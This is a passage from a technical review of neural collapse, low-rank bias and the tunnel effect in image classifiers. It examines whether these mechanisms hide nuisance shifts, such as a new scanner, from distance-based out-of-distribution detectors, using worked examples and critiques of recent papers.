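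*Beyond the Class Subspace* (2026) considers training sets in which all classes share one visual context, such as a single sensor. It observes that cross-entropy then provides no gradient to preserve features of that context, and concludes that training drives the features into the directions that separate the classes, so that domain shifts vanish. The observation is correct, but it doesn't explain why training would remove the network's response to the context. Something else, such as weight decay, would have to cause that.

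In *Domain Feature Collapse*, Yang, Kar and colleagues (2025) state the strongest version of the claim as a theorem. They split an image into class features $x_y$ and domain features $x_d$, which distinguish, for example, an X-ray from a street scene, and assume that the two are independent. If all training images share one domain, a sufficient representation $z$ that minimises the bottleneck objective has $I(x_d;z) = 0$. The proof concerns variation of $x_d$ among the training images, so it does not constrain $z$ on an image from another domain, as the grain example shows.

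Their experiments support this. They fine-tuned an ImageNet-pretrained ResNet50 on single-domain datasets and tested it on unseen classes from the same domain and on images from other datasets. With the Mahalanobis score, FPR95 averaged 59.9% for the unseen classes and 16.2% for the foreign images. If supervised features had lost the domain and kept the classes, the foreign images should instead have been harder to detect. Pretraining may account for some of the remaining domain information, but the order was the same for a ResNet50 trained from scratch with a loss that pulls images of the same class together (62.3% and 34.7%). Features that contained no domain information would have given about 95%. The foreign images also differ in their classes, so none of these tests isolates a nuisance shift.

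The paper treats poor detection as a sign of lost information, but its discussion notes that detection results set only a lower limit on $I(x_d;z)$, because a layer may hold domain information that the score uses badly. The choice of score made a large difference. For a network trained on colon tissue slides, the maximum softmax probability missed 53.0% of foreign images and the Mahalanobis score missed 12.5%. The training set mattered as much. The theorem predicts zero bits of domain information for every single-domain dataset, but the Mahalanobis score missed 3.8% of foreign images after training on kidney tissue and 52.1% after training on photographs of food.

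## Neural collapse and compression in the last layers

Goldfeld and colleagues traced the falling information in their networks to the clustering of features from the same class. Neural collapse is the end point of that clustering, where every training image of a class has the same penultimate features. Because collapse describes training images, concluding that the layer cannot represent the contrast or grain of a new scanner's images takes two further assumptions.

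### Four properties at the end of training

*Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training* (Papyan, Han and Donoho, 2020) studies classifiers that keep training after they classify practically every training image correctly. The loss is still above zero at that point because the network can always become more confident, so the weights keep changing. Papyan and colleagues trained three convolutional designs (VGG, ResNet and DenseNet) on seven datasets, from handwritten digits to ImageNet, with weight decay, equal numbers of images per class and no data augmentation.

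Let $\mathbf{h}_{i,c}$ be the penultimate feature vector of the $i$-th training image of class $c$, $\boldsymbol\mu_c$ the mean of its class and $\boldsymbol\mu_G$ the mean over all classes. The scatter of the features splits into a within-class and a between-class covariance,

$$\boldsymbol\Sigma_W = \operatorname*{Ave}_{i,c}\,(\mathbf{h}_{i,c}-\boldsymbol\mu_c)(\mathbf{h}_{i,c}-\boldsymbol\mu_c)^\top, \qquad \boldsymbol\Sigma_B = \operatorname*{Ave}_{c}\,(\boldsymbol\mu_c-\boldsymbol\mu_G)(\boldsymbol\mu_c-\boldsymbol\mu_G)^\top,$$

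which add up to the total covariance. $\boldsymbol\Sigma_W$ is the same matrix that the Mahalanobis score inverts. As training continues, four things happen, which Papyan and colleagues label NC1 to NC4:

1. $\boldsymbol\Sigma_W$ goes to zero, so the features of each class shrink to the class mean.
2. The class means, measured from $\boldsymbol\mu_G$, become equally long, and all pairs of them form the same angle, the widest that all pairs can have at once.
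3. The weight vectors of the final linear layer line up with the class means, up to a common scale.
4. The network's decision becomes the class whose mean is nearest.

Now add an enlarged heart to the hospital's two classes and suppose that training has reached this limit. All the opacity films share one feature vector, the effusion films another and the enlarged hearts a third. Measured from their common centre and scaled to length 1, these vectors point to the corners of an equilateral triangle:

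$$\boldsymbol\mu_1 = (1,\,0), \qquad \boldsymbol\mu_2 = \left(-\tfrac{1}{2},\,\tfrac{\sqrt{3}}{2}\right), \qquad \boldsymbol\mu_3 = \left(-\tfrac{1}{2},\,-\tfrac{\sqrt{3}}{2}\right).$$

With three classes, any two centered class means are 120 degrees apart, with a cosine of $-1/2$. With $C$ classes the cosine is $-1/(C-1)$. The three means form a triangle, so the differences between classes span only two dimensions of ResNet-18's 512-dimensional feature space. That plane is the class subspace, and the remaining 510 directions form the residual subspace.

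The weights point along the same three vectors, so the score for class $c$ is proportional to $\boldsymbol\mu_c^\top\mathbf{h}$. The squared distance from $\mathbf{h}$ to a class mean is $\lVert\mathbf{h}\rVert^2 + 1 - 2\boldsymbol\mu_c^\top\mathbf{h}$, so the class with the highest score has the nearest mean. A film at $(0.4, 0.3)$ scores 0.40 for opacity, 0.06 for effusion and −0.46 for an enlarged heart. If it also moves in a residual direction, all three squared distances grow by the same amount and the scores do not change.

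The measured quantities moved towards these limits in the experiments, and the within-class variation kept shrinking long after the training error reached zero. Papyan and colleagues report better test accuracy from the extra training, but the median gain was only 0.35 percentage points, and on ImageNet the ResNet lost 1.0 point and the DenseNet 2.7. They measured the fourth property on test images, where the network came to choose the class with the nearest mean. This agreement only requires a test image to fall on the right side of a boundary, so the image may still lie far from the mean.

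Their measure of the first property, $\operatorname{Tr}(\boldsymbol\Sigma_W \boldsymbol\Sigma_B^\dagger)/C$, ignores any scatter in the residual subspace, where traces of a nuisance shift such as a new scanner might survive. This is because $\boldsymbol\Sigma_B$ is zero throughout that subspace, and the pseudoinverse $\dagger$ inverts a matrix only on the directions it uses and is zero on all others. In the triangle example, suppose that the features scatter around their class means with a standard deviation of 0.1 in each of the 512 directions. The measure gives 0.013, which looks like near-total collapse. But the total within-class variance is $512 \times 0.01 = 5.12$, about five times the total between-class variance of 1. A low value therefore shows that the classes have separated cleanly, but the residual directions may still contain substantial variance.

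### Why the loss favours this geometry

A network can classify every training image correctly with features that scatter widely around their means, so the collapse needs an explanation. The usual one is the unconstrained-features model, which dates from 2020. It deletes everything below the penultimate layer and lets the optimiser choose the feature vector of each training image freely. Leaving out the offsets, the problem is

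$$\min_{\mathbf{W},\,\mathbf{h}_1,\ldots,\mathbf{h}_N} \;\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[\mathcal{L}_{\text{CE}}(\mathbf{W}\mathbf{h}_i, y_i) + \frac{\lambda_H}{2}\lVert\mathbf{h}_i\rVert^2\right] + \frac{\lambda_W}{2}\lVert\mathbf{W}\rVert^2,$$

where $\mathcal{L}_{\text{CE}}$ is the cross-entropy loss. The last term is weight decay on the final layer, and the penalty on the features stands in for weight decay on all the deleted layers.

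With $\mathbf{W}$ fixed, the bracket for one image does not involve any other image. It is a strictly convex function of $\mathbf{h}_i$ with a single minimum, and it is the same function for every image of a class, so all images of a class end up at the same point. Any component of $\mathbf{h}_i$ that $\mathbf{W}$ maps to zero raises the penalty without lowering the loss, so in this model the scatter in the residual subspace disappears too.

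The triangle follows from keeping the features and weights short. A score $\mathbf{w}_c^\top\mathbf{h}$ of a given size needs the least total squared length when the two vectors point the same way, which lines up the weights with the means. Because length is expensive, the optimum also spreads the class means as widely as it can. If $\tilde{\boldsymbol\mu}_c$ are the class means scaled to length 1, then

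$$0 \le \Big\lVert \sum_{c} \tilde{\boldsymbol\mu}_c \Big\rVert^2 = C + C(C-1)\,\overline{\cos},$$

so the average cosine between classes cannot fall below $-1/(C-1)$. Equal angles are best because cross-entropy is steep where two classes are close and nearly flat where they are far apart. One narrow angle costs more than a wide one elsewhere saves.

Real features come from weights that all images share, so changing the features of one image changes those of others. Weight decay on the lower layers also need not amount to a penalty on feature length. *Neural Collapse Is Globally Optimal in Deep Regularized ResNets and Transformers* (Súkeník, Lampert and Mondelli, 2025) shows that these complications matter less as such networks get deeper. A residual block adds a computed term to its input, so with zero weights it copies the input. Suppose $L$ blocks together must multiply a feature by about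 2.72. Each can multiply it by $1 + 1/L$ using a weight of $1/L$. The weight decay penalty, which is the sum of the squared weights, is then only $L \cdot (1/L)^2 = 1/L$, or 0.1 for ten blocks and 0.01 for a hundred.

In the proof, successive groups of blocks move the training images, one at a time, to the positions that are optimal in an unconstrained-features model. With enough depth, these moves add almost nothing to the loss, so the lowest loss the whole network can reach approaches that of the unconstrained-features model. Every global optimum of a deep enough network is then nearly collapsed. For cross-entropy, the distance from perfect collapse shrinks roughly as $1/\sqrt{L}$, so quadrupling the number of blocks $L$ roughly halves it. Súkeník and colleagues also trained networks of 2 to 34 blocks on digits, CIFAR-10 and film reviews, and the deeper ones collapsed further.

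The theorem assumes classes of equal size and LayerNorm, which rescales each feature vector to a fixed length. It describes the weights with the lowest possible loss, which training may never find. If each block has two linear layers, as in ResNet-18, the theorem also requires the weight decay on all but the last layer to weaken with depth. ResNet-18 uses batch normalisation instead of LayerNorm, so the theorem does not strictly cover it.

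Without shortcut connections the picture changes. Súkeník, Lampert and Mondelli (2024), in *Neural Collapse versus Low-rank Bias*, extended the unconstrained-features model to several layers and asked whether collapse at all of them is optimal. With more than two layers and more than two classes, it is not. The cause is a preference for low rank, meaning few active directions, that comes from penalising the weights of several layers at once. For $M$ linear layers in a row, the cheapest way to stretch inputs by the factors $\sigma_1, \sigma_2, \ldots$ along different directions has a total squared weight of

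$$M \sum_i \sigma_i^{2/M}.$$

With two layers, the penalty is 18 for nine directions of strength 1 and 80 for four directions of strength 10. With ten layers, the penalties are 90 and about 63, so the four strong directions have the lower one. A network doesn't need nine directions to separate ten classes, since ten points spaced around a circle are linearly separable in two dimensions.

Garrod and Keating (2024), in *The Persistence of Neural Collapse Despite Low-Rank Bias*, extended this result to cross-entropy. They also found that collapsed solutions are more common in the loss landscape than the competing ones, and argue that this is why experiments so often show collapse. The 2025 paper notes that shortcuts remove the conflict, because the extra layers can copy their input without any penalty. Under both accounts, the last layer of a ten-class network has at most nine active directions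 for its training images, and the low-rank account would allow fewer.

### Collapse before the last layer

If collapse occurred only at the penultimate layer, a detector could read the layer before it. Parker, Onal and colleagues (2023), in *Neural Collapse in the Intermediate Hidden Layers of Classification Neural Networks*, measured collapse throughout three networks, including VGG11 and ResNet18, on five datasets. Within-class variation fell steadily through the shallow layers and then levelled off, while the angles between class means kept widening to the end of the network. On CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, training did not significantly reduce within-class variation. Parker and colleagues used a squared-error loss, very little weight decay and no augmentation, and looked only at training images.

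Rangamani, Lindegaard and colleagues (2023), in *Feature learning in deep classifiers through Intermediate Neural Collapse*, also found that within-class covariance falls relative to between-class covariance with depth. In the top layers, the directions spanned by the class means lined up with the directions the layer's weight matrix amplifies most. Those same weights act on every input, including films from a new scanner.

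Galanti, Galanti and Ben-Shaul (2022), in *On the Implicit Bias Towards Depth Minimization in Deep Neural Networks*, used a weaker criterion. They defined a network's effective depth as the position of the first layer where picking the nearest class mean correctly classifies nearly all training images. Convolutional networks with very different numbers of layers had almost the same effective depth. On CIFAR-10, in networks with at least eight hidden layers, the nearest-mean rule classified about 100% of training images correctly from the eighth layer on, so any further layers processed classes that were already separate. These networks were trained on randomly cropped, flipped and rotated images, so the effect also occurs with augmentation.

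Galanti and colleagues then replaced some labels with random ones. The penultimate layer still separated the training images perfectly, but the effective depth increased. On handwritten digits, it rose from 5 to 10, the full depth of the network, when 2% of the labels were random. A collapsed last layer therefore does not show that the network has found the properties that define the classes, since it can collapse just as well around random labels.

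### The extractor and the tunnel

Masarczyk, Ostaszewski and colleagues (2023), in *The Tunnel Effect*, named these surplus layers the tunnel and tested what they do to unfamiliar images. They trained a linear probe on every layer of a network and divided the network at the first layer whose probe reaches 95% of the final accuracy. The layers up to that point, called the extractor, make the classes linearly separable. The remaining layers form the tunnel, which compresses the features and adds little accuracy. The table gives the layer at which the tunnel begins.

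| Network | Total layers | CIFAR-10 | CINIC-10 (ten classes) | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 13 | 4 | not reported | not reported |
| VGG | 19 | 7 | 7 | 8 |
| ResNet | 34 | 20 | 17 | 29 |

The boundary is fairly sharp in the VGG, where a stricter threshold of 98% gives the same layers. In the ResNet on CIFAR-10, that threshold moves the boundary from layer 20 to layer 29.

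Masarczyk and colleagues measured compression by the numerical rank of the covariance matrix of a layer's features, which is the number of singular values (here, the variances along its main directions) that exceed a thousandth of the largest. In the fully connected network and the VGG, the rank fell across the tunnel's layers to about ten, the number of classes in CIFAR-10. The ResNet's rank was higher and less regular, with a spike at layer 29. In the VGG's tunnel, features also moved closer to their class means while the means moved apart, much as in neural collapse.

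The numerical rank can make a layer seem to keep less information than it does, much as wide bins did in the information estimates. The rank excludes directions whose standard deviation is below about 3% of the largest, but the Mahalanobis score can still detect a small shift along them.

The tunnel forms much earlier than neural collapse. In a VGG-19, the rank of the deeper layers fell close to the number of classes within the first 75 weight updates and stayed there, so stopping training before the terminal phase would not prevent the tunnel from forming. The tunnel's weights changed less during training than the extractor's, but resetting them to their initial values still severely reduced accuracy.

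Masarczyk and colleagues then froze networks trained on CIFAR-10 and trained probes at each layer to tell apart ten classes from CIFAR-100. Accuracy usually peaked at the last layer before the tunnel and fell inside it, along with the numerical rank. They also trained networks on subsets of CIFAR-100 and probed them with CIFAR-10. With fewer training classes, the tunnel and the drop in accuracy both started earlier. Adding layers to the fully connected network only lengthened the tunnel, which always began at layer 4. More training images made no clear difference in the VGG, whose tunnel began at layer 7 on both CIFAR-10 and the larger CINIC-10.

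Masarczyk and colleagues also trained a VGG-19 on five CIFAR-10 classes and then on the other five, saving the extractor and the tunnel after each task. The first extractor joined to the second tunnel reached 92.5% accuracy on the first task, compared with 92.0% for the original pair, so the tunnel was not specific to its classes. With the second extractor, accuracy on the first task fell to about 51%. Training a new output layer on first-task images, on top of the second extractor and the first tunnel, raised it to 56.1%, while a linear probe directly on the second extractor reached 74.4%. The second extractor's output still contained much of the information that separates the first five classes, but the tunnel made much of it unavailable to a linear classifier.

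*Layer by layer, module by module* (2026) found that the final layers of a vision transformer also did worse, relative to the intermediate ones, the further the test data was from the pretraining data. It probed each layer of a transformer with 86 million parameters, pretrained on ImageNet, on a range of downstream datasets. Earlier work had found that probe accuracy in vision transformers rose towards the final layers, which the paper attributes to test data that resembled the training data.

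*Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module* (2026) reports the same pattern for a transformer of that size pretrained on ImageNet-21K, the larger version of ImageNet. Its test sets include two clear nuisance shifts, altered contrast and speckle noise. It treats lower accuracy after fine-tuning as a rough sign of a stronger shift. This accuracy was 99.2% for photographs of flowers, 99.0% for CIFAR-10, 97.2% for altered contrast and 89.6% for speckle noise. The last layers did well on the first two, and intermediate layers became more useful as accuracy fell. Accuracy after fine-tuning cannot separate the strength of a shift from the difficulty of the task, because noise makes images harder to recognise even for a network trained on noisy images.

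After fine-tuning on the new data, probe accuracy rose steadily up to the last layers. The drop in accuracy at the end of the network without fine-tuning is therefore not an inevitable result of depth. The last layers keep the information that helped on the data they were last trained on, and before fine-tuning those data contained little or no speckle noise.

### Does collapse hide a new scanner?

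The argument that collapse makes nuisance shift undetectable in a late layer has three premises. The features of training images collapse to their class means, the features of unseen normal images do the same, and the features of shifted images end up at the same points.

Training features collapse, at least approximately, in image classifiers with balanced classes that train well past zero error, but exceptions are not rare. In *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning*, Hui, Belkin and Nakkiran (2022) reproduced the collapse in many settings but still found noticeable variation among training features on CIFAR-10, SVHN and the larger photographs of STL-10. They point out that there is no reason to expect collapse in a network that sees each example only once, as many large models do. In *Are Neurons Actually Collapsed?*, Yang, Steinhardt and Hu (2023)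 present evidence that features that appear collapsed still contain fine-grained structure that depends on the input.

The collapse of unseen normal images has much less support. Hui and colleagues computed

$$\frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert \mathbf{h}(\mathbf{x}) - \boldsymbol\mu_{y}\rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}_c\,\lVert \boldsymbol\mu_c - \boldsymbol\mu_G\rVert^2}$$

separately for training and test images. Unlike the measure that Papyan and colleagues plotted, this ratio counts scatter in every direction. For the test images they used the means of the test features themselves, which favours collapse. They trained a ResNet, a DenseNet and a VGG on each of five datasets, and the ratio did not become negligible for the test images in any combination. A weaker definition, in which each test image may collapse to any one of the points, even the wrong one, also failed in a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10.

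They explain that full collapse on test images is out of reach because it would place every new image at the point of its correct class, so a network trained on ten images would already contain a perfect classifier. As the training set grew from 12,500 to 50,000 CIFAR-10 images, the test features became less scattered and the training features became more scattered, at least by the time training stopped.

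Ordinary films from the old scanner are unseen images too, so their features will scatter around the class means more than those of the training films. The layer has therefore not reduced them to their diagnoses. This may help a detector, but the wider scatter among normal films also makes shifted films harder to detect, and distance scores fitted to training films underestimate that scatter.

No part of the theory covers the third premise, that shifted images collapse along with normal ones. The unconstrained-features model replaces each training image with a free vector, so it cannot assign features to a film from outside the training set. The 2025 proof covers real networks, but its conclusion applies only to the training images. A network could satisfy all four properties and still place the features of each film from the new scanner a distance of 5 from its class mean, in a residual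 direction. Every diagnosis would stay the same, but the films' features would lie far from those of any training image.

The measurements also show that this premise does not hold in general. Strong brightness changes in hand X-rays were easy to detect at the penultimate layer, and Uselis and Oh's corrupted CIFAR-10 images generally shifted the last layer's features more than those of intermediate layers.

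Low-rank weights explain better than neural collapse how compression could make late layers miss nuisance shift, because a weight matrix applies the same transformation to every input. Suppose two consecutive layers each pass the class directions at full strength and shrink all others to a twentieth. Together they shrink a scanner's effect in those other directions 400-fold, whether or not the training data included that scanner. Ordinary variation in those directions shrinks too, so a distance score might still detect the change, but weights of exactly zero would erase it. Shortcut connections make the effect harder to remove because they add the input back after each block, so a ResNet would have to learn to subtract it. This may be why ResNets have shorter tunnels than VGGs, and Masarczyk and colleagues raise the possibility that shortcut connections play a role.

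Hui and colleagues found signs that collapse makes a network lose information about variation it saw in training. They trained a ResNet-18 to sort CIFAR-10 images into animals and objects. The animal label is the same for a cat and a frog, so species resembles a nuisance that varied during training. They then fine-tuned copies saved at different stages to recognise the eight original classes in those groups. Copies whose training features had collapsed further reached lower accuracy on this task. However, these copies had also trained for longer, and fine-tuning changed every layer, so the result does not show how much information the last layer had lost.

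The tunnel experiments tested images unlike the training data, but their probes were trained to tell new classes apart. A layer could merge unfamiliar classes and still respond clearly to blur, because a probe needs only one direction that separates blurred from sharp images. A direct test would be to train probes at each layer to detect blur in images of the original ten classes and check whether their accuracy falls where the tunnel begins.

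The pacemaker experiments suggest that compression in a long tunnel might not explain why the last hidden layer misses pacemakers. Anthony and Kamnitsas used networks with only two classes, for which the tunnel should be especially long. Yet their distance score detected pacemakers best in the deepest quarter of both networks and failed only at the last hidden layer. If compression in the tunnel had hidden the pacemakers, detection should have worsened much earlier.

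## How collapsed features can hide a shift from a distance score

Even when the features of the training films have collapsed, those of a new scanner's films may still move in a residual direction. Whether a detector catches this movement depends on what its distance score compares it with. Two papers from 2026 argue that collapse makes the movement harder to detect. Collapse concentrates nearly all the variance in the class subspace, so a distance summed over all directions hides movement outside that subspace. A small example shows that this can happen, but also that further collapse can undo it.

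### A blur in two dimensions

Suppose a network has two classes and two features. The class means lie at +10 and −10 on axis 1, so axis 1 is the class subspace and axis 2 the residual subspace. Within each class, the features are Gaussian with a standard deviation of 1 along axis 1 and 0.1 along axis 2. Blurring an image moves its features by 0.5, or five standard deviations, along axis 2. The classifier uses only axis 1, so blurring changes none of its answers.

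For sharp images, the squared Euclidean distance to the class mean averages $1^2 + 0.1^2 = 1.01$. Blurring adds $0.5^2 = 0.25$, which is small compared with the variation among sharp images (a standard deviation of about 1.4). The squared Mahalanobis distance, which divides by the variance in each direction, averages 2 for sharp images, and blurring adds $0.25/0.01 = 25$. People often add a constant to every variance because dividing by a variance close to zero is unstable. If that constant is 1, the variances become 2 and 1.01, and the score detects blur hardly better than the Euclidean one. The last column of the table gives the share of blurred images that pass when the threshold accepts 95% of sharp ones.

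| Deviation on axis 1 | Score | Sharp (mean) | Blurred (mean) | Blurred images passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Squared Euclidean | 1.01 | 1.26 | about 94% |
| 1 | Mahalanobis | 2 | 27 | under 1% |
| 1 | Mahalanobis, 1 added to each variance | 0.51 | 0.76 | about 93% |
| 0.05 | Squared Euclidean | 0.0125 | 0.2625 | under 1% |

In the last row, the classes have collapsed further, and the deviation along axis 1 has fallen from 1 to 0.05. The blur moves the features as far as before, but the Euclidean distance now detects it. Fuller collapse therefore makes a shift easier to detect, as long as the shift still moves the features.

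For any number of uncorrelated Gaussian directions with within-class variances $\lambda_i$, a movement of length $r$ raises the mean squared Euclidean distance by $r^2$, while the distance of normal images has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2\sum_i \lambda_i^2}$. The ratio

$$\frac{r^2}{\sqrt{2\sum_i \lambda_i^2}}$$

is 0.18 in the first row and 17 in the last. The distance between the classes does not appear in it. Putting the class means at ±1,000 instead of ±10 would leave every number in the table unchanged.

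### The theory of domain-sensitivity collapse

*Beyond the Class Subspace* claims that training on a single visual context removes the features of that context, and calls this domain-sensitivity collapse. An appendix gives a mechanism. It models an image as $\mathbf{x} = y\,\mathbf{a} + \mathbf{s}$, where $y = \pm 1$ is the label, $\mathbf{a}$ is a fixed direction, and $\mathbf{s}$ is a nuisance independent of the label. The feature is a linear function $\mathbf{A}\mathbf{x}$, and training minimises a logistic loss plus weight decay. Weights that respond to directions other than $\mathbf{a}$ increase the weight decay penalty without lowering the logistic loss, so the best $\mathbf{A}$ responds to $\mathbf{a}$ alone. If a scanner then adds a pattern $\boldsymbol\delta$ orthogonal to $\mathbf{a}$, the feature does not change, because $\mathbf{A}\boldsymbol\delta = \mathbf{0}$.

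This conclusion needs an extra condition, because a network can use a nuisance in one direction to cancel the same nuisance in another. Suppose one pixel records the label plus the brightness, and a second records only the brightness. The best classifier subtracts the second from the first, so it puts weight on a pixel that carries no information about the label by itself. A scanner that brightens only the second pixel will then move the feature. The linear model shows how weight decay could erase a pattern that training never used, but a trained network uses many directions besides the class direction.

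The main theorem is about the kNN distance, $S$. Let $W_1$ be the average amount by which one would have to change the scores of normal inputs to match those of foreign inputs. Suppose that the two kinds of input differ mainly in directions where training features vary little. The theorem states that

$$W_1\big(S(\mathbf{z}_{\text{ID}}),\, S(\mathbf{z}_{\text{OOD}})\big) \le L_k\,\varepsilon + 4L_k\,\tau^2, \qquad L_k \le 1.$$

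Here $\varepsilon$ is the difference that remains inside the class subspace, and $\tau^2$ bounds the average residual energy of a feature vector (its squared length in the residual subspace). The second term comes from a lemma that dropping the residual parts of two vectors changes their squared distance by at most twice the sum of their residual energies. This change averages at most $4\tau^2$ if the bound holds for both vectors, so the argument assumes that foreign inputs also have little residual energy.

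The bound fails in a simple case. Suppose every normal feature sits exactly on its class mean, with no residual part, and every foreign feature sits 0.1 away from a class mean in a residual direction. Then $\varepsilon = 0$ and $\tau^2 = 0.01$, so the theorem allows the two sets of scores to differ by at most 0.04. The actual scores are 0 and 0.1. The bound does hold for the squared distances, 0 and 0.01, and the error in the proof is in the step from squared to ordinary distances.

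That slip can be fixed, but even a correct bound would not show that detection fails. In the same case, any threshold between 0 and 0.1 separates normal from foreign inputs perfectly. Multiplying every feature by 0.01 makes $W_1$ a hundred times smaller but leaves AUROC unchanged, because AUROC depends only on how the scores rank the inputs. To show that a detector fails, one must compare the gap between the two groups with the spread within each, and collapse shrinks that spread.

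The argument about Mahalanobis distance in *Beyond the Class Subspace* relies on a constant $\lambda$ that the score adds to every variance. The residual subspace can then contribute at most the squared residual movement divided by $\lambda$ (the third row of the table), so a large $\lambda$ can hide the shift. With $\lambda = 0.01$ instead of 1, the mean score for the blurred images would rise from 1.5 to about 14, and the detector would catch nearly all of them. In a collapsed network, even a small constant can be too large. In the paper's network for colon tissue, the within-class variance summed over all 2,048 features was 0.0067, so adding 0.001 to each variance would add about 300 times that total. The score that Lee and colleagues introduced has no such constant.

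Third, scores computed from the classifier's output, such as the maximum softmax probability, barely respond to residual movement in a collapsed network. The blur in the example confirms this part of the theory, since it changed none of the classifier's answers.

### Eight training sets from single domains

The paper tests its account on eight single-domain datasets with a fine-tuned ResNet-50, much as in *Domain Feature Collapse*, and holds back about a third of the classes in each. To measure collapse, it uses the effective rank of the features,

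$$r_{\text{eff}} = \exp\Big(-\sum_i p_i \ln p_i\Big),$$

where $p_i$ is the share of the total variance that falls in the $i$-th main direction. Ten directions with equal variance give 10, while two directions with 90% and 10% of the variance give 1.38. Fully collapsed classes would give at most the number of classes minus one.

The foreign images came from collections of digits, textures, scenes, everyday objects and chest X-rays. Detection results give the share of normal images flagged as foreign when the detector catches 95% of the foreign ones. The usual definition of FPR95 reverses the two groups, but lower is better under both.

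| Training set | Classes | Effective rank | Variance within classes | Mahalanobis | kNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colon tissue | 6 | 5.2 | 0.9% | 12.7 | 13.3 |
| Food | 67 | 65.3 | 2.0% | 52.2 | 62.8 |
| Clothing | 7 | 6.2 | 2.8% | 6.3 | 14.9 |
| Satellite images | 7 | 8.1 | 6.5% | 13.7 | 31.4 |
| Kidney tissue | 5 | 5.3 | 7.2% | 3.7 | 31.5 |
| Yoga poses | 4 | 4.5 | 65.1% | 30.2 | 33.9 |
| Waste | 6 | 79.0 | 77.2% | 14.5 | 31.8 |
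| Rocks | 5 | 307.9 | 89.5% | 46.5 | 60.4 |

Six of the eight networks have an effective rank close to the number of classes, which the paper counts as severe collapse, so the geometry it predicts is common. But low rank can occur without neural collapse. In the yoga network, nearly two thirds of the variance lies within classes, but in very few directions.

The link from geometry to detection is much weaker. If collapse hid foreign images, the two networks that kept a high rank, waste and rocks, should detect them best. These two average 30.5% with the Mahalanobis score and 46.1% with kNN, compared with 19.8% and 31.3% for the six low-rank networks. The kidney tissue network gives the best Mahalanobis result despite an effective rank of 5.3.

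Eight datasets are too few to show what drives the differences, but other explanations fit better. The two worst detectors come from the two least accurate classifiers, food (52.9% test accuracy) and rocks (66.5%). Similarity to the foreign images may also matter, since many of those are ordinary photographs, like the pictures of food, rocks and yoga poses but unlike tissue slides.

Effective rank is a poor predictor of which shifts a distance score will detect. In the two-dimensional example, it is about 1.001 both before and after the further collapse, because the variance between the classes is far larger than any other variance. Yet the Euclidean distance detects the blur in only one of the two cases.

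The theory's argument requires foreign images to have negligible energy in the residual subspace. *Beyond the Class Subspace* compared the average residual energy of normal and foreign images for the six low-rank networks, using five splits of the classes for each. Foreign images had more in 28 of the 30 comparisons, and in all ten for waste and rocks. These counts do not contradict the assumption outright, because the energy could still be tiny in both groups. But a tiny amount is enough for a detector if normal images have even less. The paper also lists higher residual energy in foreign images as a prediction of its theory, which fits badly with a theorem that requires this energy to be negligible.

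The detection results suggest that scores can use this energy. Mahalanobis distance beat kNN on all eight datasets, and by 28 points on kidney tissue. The maximum softmax probability did worst, averaging 51.3% against 35.0% for kNN and 25.6% for Mahalanobis. We would expect this ordering if foreign images moved partly in low-variance directions, which the output layer ignores, a plain distance underweights and an inverse covariance amplifies. So the theory explains why confidence and, to some extent, kNN lose sensitivity in these networks, but the results give little support to its claim that Mahalanobis distance fails for the same reason.

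These experiments don't test nuisance shift directly, because none of them uses images of the same kinds of tissue taken with another microscope. The paper tests its remedy, an extra training loss meant to restore the lost directions, on the same outside datasets.

### Scoring the two subspaces separately

Peng, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking Semantic Hegemony*, start from a puzzle. A kNN detector on a CIFAR-100 classifier did about as well on handwritten digits, which look nothing like the training photographs, as on some sets of scene photographs. They explain this by the ratio between the variance in the first $d$ main directions of the features and the variance in all the others,

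$$\rho = \frac{\sum_{i \le d} \lambda_i}{\sum_{i > d} \lambda_i},$$

where $\lambda_i$ is now the total variance along direction $i$, including the differences between classes. In a WideResNet (a ResNet with many more channels per layer) they measured $\rho = 28.27$ after training on CIFAR-10 and $490.42$ after training on CIFAR-100. The remaining directions thus hold about 3.4% of the variance in the first network and 0.2% in the second. Peng and colleagues argue that an anomaly in those directions is far too short, compared with the whole feature vector, to change a nearest-neighbour distance much.

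Their detector, D-KNN, therefore scores the two sets of directions separately:

1. It scales every feature vector to length 1 and finds the main directions of the training vectors by principal component analysis.
2. It splits each vector, measured from the overall mean, into a principal part and a residual part, adds the mean back to each, and rescales both to length 1.
3. It computes a kNN distance for each part.
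4. It subtracts from each distance its average over the training images, divides by its standard deviation, and averages the two results.

The last two steps matter most. Suppose the neighbour distance of a normal image is $0.50 \pm 0.10$ in the principal part and $0.050 \pm 0.010$ in the residual part, and a new sensor raises the residual distance by 0.03. The distance in the full space is about $\sqrt{0.50^2 + 0.05^2} = 0.502$ and rises to 0.506, a change of 4% of a standard deviation. D-KNN measures each distance in its own standard deviations, so the residual distance rises by three and the principal distance does not change. Their average rises by 1.5, which is about two standard deviations of the combined score if the two parts vary independently. Mahalanobis distance similarly rescales each direction, but D-KNN needs to estimate only two scales.

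The number of principal directions $d$ is nine for CIFAR-10, one less than the number of classes. For CIFAR-100, Peng and colleagues keep just enough directions to hold 95% of the variance. That rule would normally give a ratio of about 19, not 490, so they probably computed the published ratio with a different cut-off. The ratio describes the network's features in general but may not match the split the detector used.

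On handwritten digits, D-KNN reduced the FPR95 of the CIFAR-100 network from 31.3% to 2.3%. But on the same network, the maximum softmax probability already had an FPR95 of 2.8%, and the energy score, which combines all the class scores into one number, had 0.01%. Both depend only on the part of the features that the output layer uses. The digits therefore looked abnormal in the class directions too, whereas the explanation requires them to look normal there and abnormal elsewhere. The kNN score in particular missed many of them.

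Results on other networks make the explanation harder to defend. On a DenseNet trained on CIFAR-100, plain kNN had an FPR95 of 1.6% on the digits and D-KNN had 5.5%. On a ResNet-18, plain kNN missed 83.5% of the digits and D-KNN missed 54.9%. On the WideResNet, Mahalanobis distance missed every digit at this threshold, even though it weights the low-variance directions more heavily than any other score here. Its AUROC was 43.4, so it rated the digits as more normal than real CIFAR-100 images more often than not. This may be because unseen photographs scatter far more in the residual directions than training photographs do, which would inflate their distances and leave plain images such as digits near the centre.

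D-KNN did better than kNN on average, with an FPR95 of 26.7% on the WideResNet compared with 36.8%. About 70% of that improvement came from two of the seven test sets, the handwritten digits and a related set of handwritten characters. On a set of resized scene photographs, D-KNN was slightly worse than kNN.

### Distant classes do not mask a near neighbour

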